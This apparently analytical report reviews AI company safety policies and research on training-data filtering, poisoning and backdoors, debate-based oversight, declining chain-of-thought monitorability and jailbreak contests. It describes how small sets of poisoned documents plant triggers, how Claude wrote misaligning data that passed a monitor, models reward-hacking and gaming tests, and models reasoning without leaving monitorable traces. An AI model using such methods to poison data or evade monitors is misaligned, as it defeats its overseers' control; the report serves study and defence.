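Companies score better on **red-teaming**, at least for doing it. Wang and colleagues found evidence of internal red-teaming at seven of the sixteen companies, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered all the risks named in the pledge, which range from biological weapons to models that copy themselves. In the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment. The panel credited them with testing versions of their models that do not refuse requests and with running bug bounties, but doubted the independence of their outside testers.

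The policies commit companies to less than they actually do. Stelling and colleagues found that no policy commits a company to red-teaming for unfamiliar kinds of risk, and no company scored above 10% on this. They also report that no company gives a measurable threshold for its safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. That claim seems too strong, because xAI's limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions is a measurable threshold, though a weak one.

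### "May" and "will"

Stelling and colleagues score "we may" lower than "we will". They reason that a policy should let outsiders examine a company's plans before a danger arrives, and that nobody can examine a plan the company might not follow.

Google DeepMind and xAI both revised their policies to replace commitments involving red-teaming with statements of what they may do. In version 2.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind wrote that the safety case for a model "will be updated through red-teaming" and through new work on threats. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google DeepMind could still be red-teaming as before, but stopping would no longer break its commitment. xAI's February 2025 policy committed the company to outside red-team testing of its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions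 of what it publishes.

The Future of Life Institute praised the same Google DeepMind revision for adding manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment to the framework. Both assessments are accurate because the company made its policy both broader and looser. A single overall score can hide that.

Besides using the word "may", companies can keep their options open by promising to develop a safeguard later instead of saying now what it will be. Sometimes this is the only honest option because the safeguard doesn't exist yet, but it leaves outsiders with nothing to assess.

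Companies can also define risk by comparison with other companies' models. Under Meta's policy, a model counts as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so Meta's model could fall below the threshold because a rival's is equally dangerous. If several companies define risk this way, one company's lower standards lower everyone else's without anyone breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues cite the industry's reply, from the Frontier Model Forum, that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage while less careful ones carry on. That is a real problem, but the members of the 2026 panel still blamed competitor clauses and weakened promises to pause for encouraging a race to the bottom.

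On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues accept an outside audit in place of firm wording. This is sensible, because a policy's use of "may" matters less if an auditor can see what the company did.

### What a score cannot show

The main limitation is that Stelling and colleagues read what companies wrote, not what they did. They acknowledge that a company might have good private practices and a thin policy, or a detailed policy that it ignores. They cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. Without independent audits, they say, outsiders cannot tell which kind of company they are looking at.

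These studies' scores also don't measure whether a promised process is any good. A company could score well for defining a capability threshold but set it so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It could also score well for promising outside audits and then hire auditors who don't know the subject.

The other studies have versions of the same problem. Only one of the eight White House pledges involved publishing anything, so a company that Wang and colleagues scored zero may have done nothing, or may have acted without disclosing it. When the evidence was mixed, they gave the company the point. For example, they credited Meta with protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The Future of Life Institute surveys companies directly, and five of the nine responded, but it has to assume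 that official statements are true.

Scores based on documents are also easy to improve. A typical company could raise its score from 18% to 54% by copying the best passages from its rivals, without changing anything except its policy. Sixteen of the 65 best marks belong to companies outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that ambitious promises are easier to make for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

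Early evidence gives little support to the hope that public scoring will shame companies into improving. SaferAI released a round of ratings on 65 criteria in July 2025, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. Within about two months, xAI and Google DeepMind had revised their policies, and each lost marks on several criteria. Two cases prove little, since the companies may have drafted the revisions before the ratings came out, but the ratings evidently did not stop them from making the changes.

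The panel's views matter more in the 2026 index than in the other studies because panel members chose their own weights. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. Those concerns probably make the grades harsher for every company, but they are less likely to explain why one company ranks above another. Readers can't check either effect because the institute keeps panel members' individual grades confidential. Wang and colleagues and Stelling and colleagues published the reasons for every score, so anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the results.

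### Mistral's objection

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It said its customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy a model, and "can build in the specific safety controls their context requires". It added that it is also dangerous for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that the remedy is open models that others can examine.

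A scoring system that rewards monitoring will favour companies that keep their models on their own servers. A developer cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers, or withdraw it if something goes wrong. Meta lost points for this reason in 2023, under the headings on protecting weights and preventing misuse.

But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety policy, as Mistral promised to do at Seoul. The panel also marked it down for having no published governance structure and for leaders who play down the most serious risks. And although customers can add safety controls, they and anyone else who downloads the model can also leave them out.

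The objection would be stronger if it were about training data. Unlike monitoring, filtering can remain effective after someone downloads the model, so an index that scored filtering would give open developers a fair chance to earn credit. It would also show whether Mistral filters its data.

### What a policy is for

Whether 34% is a bad result depends on what a safety policy is supposed to do. Stelling and colleagues describe two views.

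On one view, a policy is a tool for internal learning. Nobody knows yet which tests and safeguards will work, so a company writes down its current approach, tries it, and changes it. Fixed wording can get in the way, as Anthropic said its three-month testing interval did. Someone who holds this view would see a low score as normal for a young field and use the 65 criteria as a list of things to try next. They might distrust a high score, since it could mean the company committed to methods before learning whether they work.

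On the other view, a policy is a means of accountability. Regulators, investors and the public need to know in advance what a company will do, and to be able to show afterwards if it didn't. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both treat the policies this way. A median of 18% then means outsiders can hold most of these companies to very little. Stelling and colleagues do not say which purpose should take priority, but they conclude that the policies as written suit internal learning better than accountability.

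The need to keep learning is a good reason for a company to leave its methods open, but it doesn't justify dropping a commitment without saying why, because a company that has learned something can usually say what it was. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, it published a long explanation that critics could argue with. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes in wording at xAI and Google DeepMind.

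Companies could also commit to reporting specific information without committing to particular methods. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies state the goal of each commitment and the evidence that would show they had met it, with technical detail in an appendix if necessary. They suggest that companies publish a report six months later on what they did. A company might promise to publish how many hours its red-teamers spent and how many of their attacks worked, and still change its methods whenever it found better ones.

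Fines may push companies the other way, towards weaker promises. If a company can be penalised for breaking its own policy, its lawyers have a good reason to replace "will" with "may", even if its engineers work as before.

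## Experiments on filtering and screening training data

Filtering training data can make a model measurably worse at a dangerous subject. In one experiment, the model stayed worse even after researchers worked hard to teach it the subject. But other experiments, most of them from 2026, show that harmful training data can look harmless to the people and programs checking it. A developer's promise to filter out a named hazard is therefore worth much more than an assurance that a dataset is safe.

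### How a filter works

A full filtering experiment has seven steps:

1. Define the hazard, for example "detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more dangerous".
2. Label examples. Experts or other models mark a set of documents as hazardous or harmless.
3. Train a classifier on the labelled examples, so that it can score how hazardous any new document looks.
4. Set a cut-off score. A low cut-off catches more hazardous documents but discards more harmless ones.
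5. Remove every document that scores above the cut-off.
6. Train a model from scratch on what is left and, for comparison, a second model on the unfiltered data.
7. Test both models on the dangerous subject and on ordinary tasks.

The comparison model is the main expense in testing a filter. A company is unlikely to train a second frontier model just to measure its filter's effect, so most of the evidence comes from small models.

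Suppose a dataset has a billion documents and 0.1% of them, or one million, are hazardous. A filter that catches 95% of the hazardous documents leaves 50,000 behind. If it also flags 1% of the harmless ones, it discards about 10 million of them, and only about 9% of what it discards is hazardous.

A developer could pass the flagged documents to a second classifier before discarding them. If the second classifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would cut the number of harmless documents lost from 10 million to about 100,000. But it would also put back 5% of the hazardous documents it reviewed, so the number of hazardous documents left in the data would nearly double, to 97,500.

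Neither error rate measures whether the documents the filter misses affect what the model learns. If 200 documents explain a crucial step and the filter misses ten, the model may still learn that step from those ten, so the experiment has to end with a test of the model.

### Models that never saw the dangerous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), aiming for models that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons. Their first filter was a blocklist of about 6,000 terms, according to a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, by EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab behind much of the work. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A classifier could then review the rest, using less than 1% of the computing power that training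 took.

The strongest version of the filter skipped the classifier and dropped everything the blocklist flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. Most of these must have been harmless, but the models still showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

The standard test of what the models knew, WMDP-Bio, has multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing should score about 25%, so a model can beat chance without knowing the biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and made a second version in which a model never sees the possible answers side by side. On the second version, the filtered models did about as well as random guessing.

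The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of biology text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 training steps, over ten times longer than models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. One of those methods, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, which had no such effect on the filtered models. This matters for any developer whose customers fine-tune its models for harmless purposes.

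O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting good text to train on, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. That would discourage an amateur much more than a government.

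Anthropic also tried filtering, with a smaller effect than its headline figure suggests. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported that removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons cut a model's performance on dangerous questions by 33%. That figure is the drop in the model's lead over random guessing, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8% on a test where guessing scores 25%, so even without filtering the model did little better than guessing. The team chose this filtering cut-off after trying several, which may slightly overstate the effect. It found no significant loss on ordinary tasks, and did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

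Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers may be more useful for judging a company's promise. They had no labelled documents, so they used models to write hazardous and harmless ones, and compared several methods on these. The best classifier got an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of hazardous documents a filter catches with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous). But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained without any filter. They suspect that the test documents did not resemble real ones.

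A high F1 score can also mislead when hazardous documents are rare. A filter that catches 96% of hazardous documents and wrongly flags 4% of harmless ones has an F1 score of 0.96 on a test set split evenly between the two. In a dataset where one document in a thousand is hazardous, only about one in 43 of the documents it flags would be hazardous. If a company publishes only its classifier's accuracy, readers won't know how the filter affected the model.

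Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because models this small cannot do anything truly dangerous. They compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, and both methods worked better on larger models. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the largest document-filtered model with about 1/30.

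Labelling errors weakened the filter considerably, even when the researchers added only a few. A stricter cut-off could make up for a poor classifier, though it somewhat weakened the model's other abilities. When Rathi and Radford later taught the model trained with document filtering to refuse medical questions, it refused ordinary questions almost as often. The models trained with token filtering did not have this problem.

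### Filtering does not control what a model reads later

A model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and gave the models each question with the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together.

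This limit is serious now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a model can find the dangerous text, the person using it could find it too, so the model adds little. That reply is fair for a single fact but less convincing for a difficult procedure, because a model can also explain a paper to someone who would not have understood it alone.

Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for changing behaviour. Earlier studies removed toxic text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filters can remove a technical fact because it comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Still, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data affects how well a model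 later behaves, and that further training weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

### A few hundred documents can be enough

Someone may also plant harmful documents in training data, which researchers call poisoning. A common aim is to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the training data included 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training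 text.

When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to drop its refusals after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

A filter that caught 95% of the 250 documents would leave about 12, too few for this attack. But the filter would have to target this kind of document, and a classifier trained to detect dangerous biology is unlikely to flag gibberish. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably miss the backdoor too, because they would not include the trigger. Producing gibberish is also easy to teach and measure, so the result does not show that 250 documents could make a model carry out subtle sabotage.

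### Data that looks harmless

Some training data passes on a trait without containing any visible sign of it. Cloud and colleagues introduced an experiment on this effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the set-up. Researchers tell a model that it loves cats and have it write sequences of numbers. They discard any output that refers to the trait, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy sometimes starts to favour cats.

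Abilities can spread this way too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a model to count letters, had it answer unrelated questions, and fine-tuned a second model on the answers. The second model's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. A filter for text about a hazard would find nothing in data like this. The result matters for companies that train models on other models' output, as Anthropic does with some of its internally generated data.

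How widely the effect occurs is less clear. Cloud and colleagues found that it occurred only when the two models had the same starting point. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training only a small addition to the model. This explanation is not settled, because a later study found a related effect with full fine-tuning too, although it usually disappeared as training went on.

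Anthropic's researchers then searched for harmful data that looks innocent. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had Claude write fine-tuning examples that would make a small experimental model misaligned. The examples had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its real training data, and Claude succeeded when given enough attempts.

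The contest was deliberately one-sided, because Claude could practise against the monitor and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences, so the experiment doesn't show how often such data turns up by accident. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. But the results from Balcells Obeso and colleagues are a concrete reason not to treat a lack of flags as proof of clean data. They were published in October 2026, the same month Anthropic retired its routine check of post-training data after the check had flagged nothing new.

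It is unclear how lasting this kind of misalignment is. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that misalignment caused by fine-tuning on a narrow task was sensitive to seemingly minor features of the data. A few good examples appeared to remove it almost at once, but much of that effect depended on the length of the answers. This finding is little help to an auditor, who would have to predict which minor features matter.

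### Clean data can make poison stronger

Checking each dataset separately can also miss the danger of poisoned data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data with almost no effect by itself can create a backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data.

In their simplest experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

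Clarke and colleagues think the clean data provides a contrast. In the poisoned examples, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model has little reason to connect German with the name. The clean examples show the same task without the name or the trait. The researchers express this in a simple formula for L, the share of the trait the model shows when the trigger is present:

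L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and rises to 76% when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. The researchers chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to 72% is little evidence for the formula, but the formula reproduces the general pattern.

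The same thing happened with misalignment, though the effect was smaller. In the poisoned data, a model gamed its tests under an instruction that told it to. Training on this data alone raised the rate of misaligned answers under that instruction from 4.3% to 6.7%. When clean examples made up most of the mixture, the rate reached 15.7%, but it barely changed under an ordinary instruction. These are each run's highest rates, so the effect looks somewhat larger than it would with averages.

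An auditor who trained a test model on the suspicious batch alone could therefore clear it by mistake. A useful promise to audit data would have to cover the mixture the company trains on. Planting known errors in a sample is a good way to measure how well a check works, but it would not expose this problem unless the planted items included such combinations.

### What a company could claim

All of these experiments used models much less capable than the ones safety policies are about, and most measured a harmless substitute for the real danger.

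| Study | Largest model | Stage of training | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Pretraining | Biology questions related to weapons |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium", size not given | Pretraining | Multiple-choice questions related to weapons |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Pretraining | Medical knowledge |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | Pretraining and fine-tuning | Gibberish, a switch of language, lost refusals |
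| Balcells Obeso and colleagues | "Small" | Fine-tuning | Misaligned behaviour |
| Clarke and colleagues | 8 billion | Fine-tuning | German answers, an old-fashioned persona, misaligned answers |

Nobody can safely assume that these results hold for the largest models, and the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that filtering worked better as models grew, but they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses. A filter that catches a fixed share of hazardous documents also misses more of them as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues found that planting a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the dataset. An important open question for any company relying on a filter is whether the same is true of dangerous knowledge in a frontier model.

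A company could still make a useful claim about its own filter. It could report the filtered model's accuracy on a named test alongside that of an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. It could also state a level that the filtered model's accuracy stayed below after a specified amount of fine-tuning. If training a second frontier model is too expensive, the company could publish this comparison for a smaller pair of models, along with the frontier model's own score with its other safeguards switched off. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

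No experiment of this kind can support the claim that a dataset is safe. To justify that claim, a company would have to rule out hazards it had not thought to define, traits that leave no visible sign in the text, and examples that are harmful only in combination.

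## Experiments on oversight, red-teaming and adversarial training

Experiments moderately support promises of oversight. Help from other models often makes a weak judge more accurate, but the gains are uneven, and oversight succeeds less often as the supervised model becomes more capable relative to its supervisor. Red-teaming produces more reliable figures, although each one applies only to the attackers who took part, the time they had and the model version they attacked. The evidence for adversarial training is the most limited, and most of it concerns attacks the developer already knew about.

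### How researchers test oversight

Methods for supervising work that nobody can check are hard to test, because nobody can mark the results. Researchers therefore test these methods on questions whose answers they know, using a judge who doesn't know the answers, either a person from outside the field or a weaker model. If the judge does better with the method than without it, the method may also help when no one has the answer.

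Researchers have tested debate more than any other oversight method. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge picks one. They hope that a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument without help will recognise it when an opponent points it out. In a simpler version, one model writes a critique listing the problems in another's answer, and the judge reads it before deciding.

In weak-to-strong supervision, a weaker model labels a set of examples and a stronger model trains on those labels, with no judge involved. The question, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains, is whether the stronger model can outperform its supervisor. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong one would reach 90% if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 80% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered two thirds of the gap.

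Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge may ask it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that most real use of AI looks like consultancy, since a person typically reviews one model's answer and decides whether to accept it. Several experiments have found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate. But in many of them the researchers made the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy look worse than it would if the model argued for the answer it thought was right.

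Another weakness of debate's early successes is that in many of the tests the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, so debate helped partly by revealing quotations from it. The advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. This matters for a company's promise about oversight, because an engineer who reviews a model's code already has the code and needs help understanding it.

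### What debate and critiques add

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on human judges who started with an opinion. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for the opposing statements, taking three turns each.

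Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement under debate is probably real, but the final level is not impressive, since guessing would be right half the time. The study had 507 human participants across five experiments, so with about 100 people in each, the margin of error on 57.6% is roughly ten points either way. The best result came from weighted voting, which combined several people's votes, gave more weight to the more confident ones, and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

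Results were less consistent when models were the judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A company that replaces its human reviewers with a weaker model therefore cannot assume that results from human judges will carry over.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer a plausible explanation for such mixed results. They had one model solve programming and logic problems, a critic agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The judge could see the whole problem. In three of five pairings of strong and weak models, debate scored 14 to 16 points higher than consultancy on a measure that combines how well the judge recognises right and wrong answers. The other two pairings showed no effect.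 With a simpler prompt, one of the three that improved gained only 7 points.

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less itself once it had the critic's opinion. That drop in checking should concern any company that adds an AI reviewer to a human process, because a second opinion can make the first reviewer less careful.

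Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. A developer could therefore get most of the value from a single critique, which uses fewer resources than a debate. Before relying on one, it could run the check that Elasky and colleagues suggest, which is whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies the critic's claims. The rule behind this check is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings, and all the problems had answers a computer could check, unlike research plans or policy advice.

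The weakest judges may do better when models collaborate than when they debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This improved on debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did slightly worse than debate for two stronger ones. The comparison used only one pair of models.

These experiments all measure how much a method helps a judge make a single judgement. Developers also want to use the judgements to train models, and this training can reward a model for exploiting its judge. Carro and colleagues cite two recent studies with differing results. One found that training with debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. The other found that debate training improved mathematical reasoning but also taught the debaters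 to exploit the judge.

### Success falls as the gap grows

A company that promises to supervise "models smarter than us" does not say how much smarter. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how much the size of that gap matters. They had models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight, and rated every model in each role.

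The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these game ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. More capable opponents had much higher game ratings in some games but barely higher ones in others.

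They used the fitted curves to study a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises an even stronger one. Smaller steps make each link more likely to succeed, but the chain fails if any link fails. Four links that each succeed 90% of the time give a chain that succeeds only 66% of the time. The table shows the estimated success rate for an opponent 400 general points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game.

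| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side that is telling the truth | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who picked sides at random in Debate would score 50%, so at this gap the judge adds almost nothing, even though Debate has by far the highest success rate. In the other games, a random player would almost never win. The rates fall further against stronger opponents.

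The 9.4% and the other figures come from lines fitted to games between models that are now old, and the researchers told the opponents to misbehave, so 9.4% is not the chance of controlling a real system. In Wargames, another model narrated the story and decided who had won, and it tended to repeat itself, with the same invented scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, appearing in 12% of the games. The general pattern is more believable than the numbers. It is also partly encouraging, because in Debate and Wargames more capable overseers did better while more capable opponents did not, and a developer has some choice over which kind of task its oversight depends on.

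A promise of oversight means little unless the developer says who or what oversees the model, how much less capable the overseer is than the model, and how often the overseer caught planted mistakes at that capability gap.

### Monitoring is getting harder

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. In March 2026 the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. The finding in the title helps monitoring because a model with little control over its reasoning will have difficulty leaving out anything incriminating.

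*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) was less reassuring. It reports, from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models before release, that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some of them faster than the institute expected. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out.

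Part of the cause seems to be that models are improving. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study done at OpenAI, found that models with better pretraining, measured by how well they predict text, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also give models more control over what they write. The researchers say these two abilities are imperfect indicators of whether a monitor would catch something. But if the researchers are right, a developer's monitoring system could become less effective with each new model even if the system stays the same.

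Some evidence suggests that developers can reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's eventual output. This stage improved monitoring in all three test models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Nobody has yet shown that it works on a frontier model.

OpenAI did disclose the problem in Astra's system card. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it reported that the model's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of earlier models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes making such disclosures regular. It breaks monitoring into a chain of five conditions, ending with the monitor catching the harm, and proposes publishing an indicator for each. Readers could then see which condition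 had weakened, which they can't learn from a general statement like "we monitor our models' reasoning".

### What a red-team result measures

The usual summary of a red-team exercise is the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. When no attack succeeds, the true rate could still be above zero, but the number of attempts limits how high it could plausibly be, as with the 1,000 clean requests earlier.

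If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 0.1%.

The calculation depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If 30 people each make 100 small variations on the same idea, the 3,000 attempts may count as little more than 30, and the limit would then be nearer 10%. The limit also covers only attacks like the ones the testers tried, so a method that nobody thought of could work every time.

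Even an attack success rate of 0.1% may be too high. An attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts at that rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and making 1,000 attempts with software takes little effort. A developer therefore needs to consider how many attempts an attacker can make before somebody blocks the account.

Public contests show how much the number of attempts matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts worked. That is about 3.4%, but the paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, so the two figures must count or average the attempts differently. Either figure alone would give quite a different impression of how safe the models were.

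Indirect attacks, which arrive in material the model reads, such as an email, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly by the user. With a selected set of the contest's attacks, ten tries were enough to break nearly every targeted rule on most models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) describes a newer contest focused on indirect attacks, in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models on the market and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at times, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparisons like this are more informative than a single company's result because the same crowd attacked every model under the same rules.

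Another useful measure is how long skilled testers take to get past a model's safeguards, which tells a customer or regulator more than a statement that the red team found some issues. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. Every system remained vulnerable.

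### Anthropic's classifiers as a test case

Anthropic's work on constitutional classifiers is probably the best-documented test of a company's safeguards. The classifiers screen what users ask and what the model answers, and Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic calls this list a constitution, but it is separate from the constitution that describes how Claude should behave.

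For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a guarded model through a bug bounty, and an estimated 183 took an active part. They looked for one method that would get detailed answers to all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found one. The researchers estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. The range is wide because the estimate comes from surveys that got fewer than sixty responses, judging by the payments for them ($50 each, almost $3,000 in all).

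The rule of three applies to people as well as attempts. If none of 183 attackers succeeded, then probably fewer than 1.6% of similar people, or one in 61, would succeed with similar effort. That is a respectable result, but it doesn't rule out that some would succeed.

The version attacked in the long human test refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a better one and tested it mainly with automatically generated attacks. The new classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. With them, the system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and used about 24% more computing power than the model without them. The long human test and the low refusal figure belong to different systems, so quoting them together would make both look better than their own results justify. In February 2025 Anthropic opened the improved version to a week-long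 public challenge, and four of 339 participants got past all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

This was still good work, because Anthropic published the baseline, the drawbacks and the later failure, so outsiders can see what the safeguards achieved. The successor system, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), cut refusals of ordinary requests to 0.05% and went through 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Its tests used eight questions, and models graded the answers. An attack counted as a success if its answers scored at least half as high as those from a model without safeguards.

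The definition is reasonable, but Anthropic could have set the threshold somewhere other than half. More attacks would have counted as successes at 30%, and fewer at 80%. The most dangerous detail in an answer to a weapons question might also be a small part of it, so an answer that falls short of half could still be dangerous. Readers can take this into account only because Anthropic stated the rule.

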